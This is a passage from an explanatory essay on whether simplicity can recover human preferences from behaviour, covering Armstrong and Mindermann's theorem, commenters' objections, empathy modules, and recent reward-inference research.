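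| Same length | 1 to 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| 5 bits shorter | 1 to 32 | −0.94R | Discourages it |

So Kokotajlo is right that a small difference can be enough if it is in the right direction. The difference might not even be small. One NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft objected that the number of pairs counted as "simplest" grows exponentially with the constant that defines "similar". The maximum odds also grow exponentially with that constant, so if it were 200 bits, Proposition 8 would allow odds of up to 2²⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of either twin.

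Now add the three degenerate pairs, and suppose that the intended pair is 300 bits longer than the indifferent and greedy ones, as it might be if Conjecture 9 is true. Let each reversed pair again be 5 bits longer than its original. The intended pair now has 2^(−300) times the weight of the greedy pair, or about 5 × 10^(−91). The indifferent pair contributes nothing to the average, because its reward is zero everywhere. What remains is roughly

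0.48 × R_π + 2 × 10^(−91) × R,

where R_π is the greedy pair's reward function, which gives 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes. In the evening, television scores 0.48 and exercise scores practically nothing, so the assistant keeps the person on the sofa. The intended reward function can do no more than break ties. The sign-reversed twin is still 32 times less likely than the intended pair, but that no longer helps anyone.

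If instead the intended pair is the simplest, and the indifferent and greedy pairs are each 5 bits longer, the average is about 0.88R + 0.03R_π. Exercise then scores 0.88 in the evening and television scores 0.03, so the assistant gets it right. Both calculations leave out every other compatible pair, and there could be a great many. But the person behaves identically in the two cases, so the assistant could never tell from watching which one it was in.

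## Can evidence beyond behavior settle what a person wants?

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem but thought they should have looked for the simplest account that fits all our evidence, rather than the simplest planner-reward pair that fits a person's policy. People say things like "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now", most would object to the idea that they want nothing, and we know a good deal about how human minds evolved. The commenter thought this evidence ruled out the degenerate pairs, at least in familiar kinds of situation. A mind picked at random from all possible minds might really have a degenerate description, but even an alien from our own universe would have evolved somehow and might tell us what it valued.

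But what people say is part of their policy, so the indifferent pair already predicts the remark about exercising. It describes someone who wants nothing and who sometimes says that a more rational person would be out running. In the greedy pair, making the remark earns a reward of 1. So the remark counts against these pairs only if we assume that people usually know what they want and tell the truth about it. Armstrong similarly replied that a claim about one's own wants is a speech act, and that an observer needs some way to tell whether it is true. He thought that brain data raised the same problem. A scan can show which cells are active while someone watches television, but an observer needs a way of interpreting that activity to call it enjoyment, habit or regret.

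Kokotajlo liked the commenter's idea and agreed that it marked a real difference from physics, since physical systems don't make statements about the laws they follow. The idea needs only the modest assumption that people's sincere remarks about their own wants are mostly true. Few of us would dispute this, and it would eliminate all three degenerate pairs. The assumption takes one line of English but is much harder to write as a program, because the program has to recognize which sounds are remarks about wants and which of those are sincere.

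In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong accepts that such assumptions are necessary and tries to choose good ones. He looks for preferences in the mental models people use to compare imagined outcomes. If someone imagines tomorrow after a run and after another evening of television, and likes the first better, they have what Armstrong calls a partial preference. He proposes combining many partial preferences into one utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. When they conflict, he proposes using people's own views about their preferences to decide which should take priority.

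### Why people manage it

People work out what others want all day long, and the others often confirm that they got it right. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, and Armstrong admitted that he had found the result counterintuitive himself. His explanation is that humans have an *empathy module*, which estimates another person's preferences from their behavior, and a prediction module, which uses the estimate to guess what the person will do next. Both evolved, and they vary little from one person to the next. Let E_H and E_J be the empathy modules of two observers, h_K what they see of Kim's behavior, and h\*_K what Kim knows of it from the inside. Then

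E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(h\*_K).

The two observers agree with each other and with Kim. Anyone who has the module can therefore infer preferences from behavior, but the module contains assumptions that nobody derived from the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise conclude that, since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

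The module makes its conclusions feel simple. Armstrong compares this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that some of the things people find easiest, such as social skills, are among the hardest to program. His example in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* is thunder. "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation than electromagnetism to someone who already has the machinery for understanding anger, but a program that included that machinery would be far longer than one for the equations of electromagnetism.

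This may overstate how much an AI system would lack. People's judgments of one another are part of their behavior, so a program that reproduces a whole human policy has to reproduce the workings of the empathy module in some form. Someone would still have to specify where the module is and that the system should rely on it, but that might take much less information than writing a module from scratch.

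However, Armstrong expects the empathy module to fail in unusual situations, such as a future in which people can redesign their own minds, and it gives somewhat different answers in different cultures. He gives the example of programmers building a clickbait detector. They collect examples of clickbait, train a neural network on them and adjust it until the results look right. In doing so, they use their own empathy modules to decide which articles people click on without really wanting to read, though they may think of this as debugging. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but he warns that a system that has learned the programmers' judgments of typical articles may do badly on unfamiliar ones.

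### Looking inside the agent

If behavior doesn't settle what a person wants, an observer might look at the process that produces the behavior. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowing its policy. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the behavior. *Labeled white-box* knowledge (Armstrong's term is "structured") also includes what the parts of the algorithm are, for example which part holds beliefs and which holds preferences.

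An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows what the second level can add. Alice is playing poker against Bob. The cards on the table include a king and two tens, and she holds two more kings, so only the other two tens can beat her. Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, so going by the cards alone, she is almost certain to win. But Bob has been betting as if he had a very strong hand. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands.

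Alice might call because she wants the money, or because she wants Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both can explain the call. The paper gives two short algorithms Alice might be following. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the second estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* one half. Both make her call here, but anyone who reads the code can see that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

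That reading relies on the names of the variables. If we replaced "chance of winning" and "Bob's behavior" with random strings, the code would run exactly as before, and we would have to work out what each quantity stood for. Brains don't come with variable names. (We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, though, we would then be relying on the assumptions that we always make about other people.)

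Armstrong thinks simplicity is very effective for getting from the black box to the white box, but not for attaching the labels. If we require only that an agent has beliefs and preferences that feed into something that selects actions, the simplest labeling may reduce the beliefs and preferences to wires that pass information along and call everything else the action selector, which is the indifferent pair again. He proposes adding more of what we know about preferences, for example that they change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting usually indicate anger. In his optimistic scenario, a few such assumptions are enough for an algorithm to work out the rest. In his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that an algorithm can't separate them even with a long list of examples.

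A commenter suspected that simplicity would help identify preferences more than Armstrong allowed. When hockey teams change ends for the second period, every player starts shooting at the opposite goal. An account in which each team aims to score in the other's net needs only one detail changed, while an account without aims has to describe the new movements from scratch. Armstrong replied that the division that gives the shortest description probably isn't the best one for picking out preferences, but he agreed that this was worth testing. The hockey example favors Kokotajlo's side because including aims makes the description shorter. But hockey players try to score openly and fairly competently, and preferences are harder to infer when people fail at what they are trying to do.

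### Is there a reward function to find?

Armstrong rejects the assumption we have made so far, that a person has a true reward function to find. He thinks that attributing preferences to an agent is a *stance* we take toward it for some purpose, and that there is no further fact about which preferences it really has. He writes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a superintelligent AI could have all the world's video feeds and perfect predictions of human behavior, still conclude that humans are fully rational, and "not be wrong."

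Veedrac, the commenter whose remarks had prompted that post, found this hard to believe. In Veedrac's view, anyone who denies that Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony is mistaken about the world. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. We can number a thermometer so that hotter things get higher numbers or lower ones, but some things really are hotter than others. In the same way, our freedom to choose among many reward functions might be a fact about the mathematics and not about the person. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, and that it was enough that people could define their preferences through empathy and reflection.

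Another commenter objected that similar reasoning would prove that computers have no files. A physicist could in principle predict everything a laptop does without using the idea of a file, and could define "file" in many perverse ways. We still manage with a rough definition, such as whatever appears in the file viewer. The commenter suggested a similarly rough definition of values, that what people actually do serves their values better than most other things they could have done. This would exclude the anti-greedy pair, and probably the sign-reversed version of the intended pair. It is also a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense, because it is a claim about how competent people are. Armstrong noted elsewhere that many of his disagreements come down to him saying that a conclusion does not follow without some assumption, and the other person saying that the assumption is obviously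 true.

Kokotajlo was unsure whether the split into planner and reward is a natural fact, and here he ended up close to Armstrong. He expected that a better theory of the mind would bring new concepts, and that the simplest account of what generates someone's behavior would have many components, not two. People would then have to argue about which components an AI system should be faithful to (the "reward") and which it should try to improve on (the "planner"). Suppose one component makes a person seek approval and another makes them tire of long tasks. Knowing exactly how both work would not tell us whether to respect them or help the person overcome them. Kokotajlo thought that such disputes might be impossible to resolve, and that in this sense Occam's razor is definitely not enough.

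### The donor and the wasp

Kokotajlo also offered an example in which the razor seems to work. Someone says they care about the poor, but gives little, gives conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. One explanation is that they do care, with a separate excuse for each of these facts. The other is that they want their peers, and themselves, to *believe* they care. Both fit the behavior, but the second is much simpler. Many people would conclude that the donor doesn't really care, and would give this simplicity as their reason. Kokotajlo took this as a sign that we use something like Occam's razor to infer motives, though he said one case could not prove much.

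An assistant that thought the donor cared about helping others would suggest better charities, while one that thought the donor wanted to seem caring might arrange public recognition. The donor's testimony doesn't settle which explanation is right, because someone who wanted to seem caring would say the same things. Assuming that what people say about their wants is mostly true favors the first explanation, but the second is simpler.

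*Goal-directedness*, a forum post on how to tell when an agent is pursuing a goal, describes a case where the same kind of reasoning goes wrong. A wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water. "It wanted sugar" explains the behavior reasonably well, but "it wanted to be in the trap" scores higher on most measures that combine accuracy with simplicity, because the trap is where the wasp ended up. Likewise, a chess program that loses more often than it wins may look as if it is trying to lose. The post proposes letting explanations include limits on what the agent knows, believes and can work out, so that the wasp can be described as wanting sugar and not understanding traps.

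More observation helps up to a point. If wasps wanted to be in traps, they should enter empty ones and ignore an open jar of jam, so watching them in both situations would refute the simple version of the theory. A defender could reply that wasps want traps but mistake anything sweet for one. That theory fits the same behavior and is about as short as "wants sugar, doesn't understand traps". We reject it because we know that sugar feeds wasps and traps kill them, and we assume that evolution gave wasps wants that roughly match what is good for them. The commenter wanted to include this sort of evidence, and it works well for wasps. It is less reliable for people because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

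### What recent methods assume

Researchers who infer rewards in practice need information that behavior alone does not provide. Schwarzer and colleagues get it by training a neural network on recordings of behavior labeled with the correct rewards. The network in their method, Supervised Reward Inference, learns to predict rewards directly from behavior, without modeling the planner. They prove that, as the data grow, the method comes to perform as well as any method could with the same recordings. The proof assumes that the network is sufficiently flexible, that training is perfect, and that the behavior it is later applied to comes from the same distribution as the training behavior.

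They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 recordings per task and 10,000 sample states labeled with their rewards. In one test, the recordings showed only gestures, in which the arm reached toward where an object should go but never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Three standard methods that learn from demonstrations alone made no progress. The network also worked when the arm consistently headed for the wrong place, including the mirror image of the right one. The labeled examples make it possible to distinguish an arm whose goal is on the left from one whose goal is on the right but which always goes the wrong way, even though the two behave the same.

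The robot's performance depended heavily on labeled data. With the full training set, it closed 93% of the distance on a simple reaching task and 78% on a harder one that involved moving an object. With only 80 tasks and 100 labeled states per task, the figures fell to 50% and 2%. The labels came from the simulator, where a programmer had written the rewards. Nobody has written down a person's rewards in this way, so somebody would have to judge what the people in the training examples wanted, and that judgment would require normative assumptions. Schwarzer and colleagues list learning from estimated rewards as an open problem.

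Economists have faced a similar problem for decades. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust survey their methods alongside those of machine learning. Both fields usually assume that people maximize expected reward and that any apparent randomness comes from factors the observer can't see. Even with these assumptions, there are too many unknowns. In the example of the morning and the evening, an observer has two numbers, the chance of exercising at each time, but the reward function has four. Rawat and Rust point out that a researcher can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. This reward function closely resembles the greedy pair and fits the behavior perfectly, but it can give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

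The usual remedy is to assume part of the answer. In a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, researchers assumed that giving up on a story has a value of zero and used this to infer the value of reading on. In a 2025 study of professional tennis, researchers assumed that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, and used this to infer what servers believed about where to aim. Few people would question that assumption, but it would be wrong for a player who had taken a bribe to lose. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption of this kind can still fit the behavior perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data.

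Such methods can still be very useful. The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust, used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off time, distance, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

How much an observer can infer also depends on what they assume about the person's mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If we know only that the learner's average regret shrinks toward zero, we can infer which action they prefer in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the others. If we assume that they are noisily rational, we can estimate the whole reward function with a guaranteed limit on the error. But a learner would have to know the exact value of every action to be perfectly noisily rational, and no real learner does.

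All of this work takes behavior as the evidence for preferences. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an observer who already knows the preferences can predict the behavior. They study AI systems, not people, and make strong assumptions in the observer's favor. They assume that the system has a model of cause and effect, always picks the action with the highest expected utility, and is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it trained. They also assume that the observer can see the utility the system obtains.

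In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. The observer wants to predict its choice for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in the training data. Their equations imply that, for the new patients, the second treatment succeeds 80% of the time and the first 20% under one model, while the second succeeds 40% of the time and the first 80% under the other. The AI would therefore choose the second treatment if it had learned one model and the first if it had learned the other, and observing it in the original environment can't show which it learned. The theory limits the second treatment's expected advantage under the AI's model to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, but that range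 is too wide to rule out either choice. Observing the AI in more environments would narrow it.

Armstrong and Mindermann gave their observer the complete policy, so it didn't have to guess what the person would do in new situations. A real observer has to guess that and then decide which of those actions would be mistakes.

### Learning the assumptions from people

People have written down a great many judgments about what other people want and where they go wrong. A language model that learned from this text might pick up the assumptions that Armstrong wants to supply, without anyone programming them in. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tests one version of this idea. Someone walks toward one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed, and the system has to infer which food they like. A language model suggests possible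 preferences and works out what a person with each of them would probably do. The system then favors the preferences whose predicted behavior best matches what the person did. In a first study, it came up with suitable hypotheses and drew sensible conclusions from the person's movements.

A second study compares the system with simpler uses of language models and with an "optimal" model, which calculates the person's likely preferences directly using the rules of probability. The optimal model needs a rule for how preferences lead to actions, such as people tending to walk toward food they like. It would infer the wrong preferences for someone who always walked toward the food they hated. So a high score would show that the language model had learned roughly the same assumption the researchers made.

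*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models for an earlier step, which is working out from the context what else a person could have done. What we infer from an action depends on what we think the alternatives were. If someone gives a friend a lift, for example, it matters whether the driver would otherwise have stayed in bed or was going that way anyway. Standard tests give the observer a list of alternatives, but here a language model generates them, as a stand-in for human memory.

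If language models turn out to do this well, Armstrong's optimistic scenario will look more likely, because a system will have been shown to be able to learn from data how people distinguish wants from failings. This would not contradict the theorem, since the text records how people judge one another, and relying on those judgments means assuming that they are right. Where people disagree, as they might about the donor, the text will contain both judgments, and someone will have to decide which one the system should act on.
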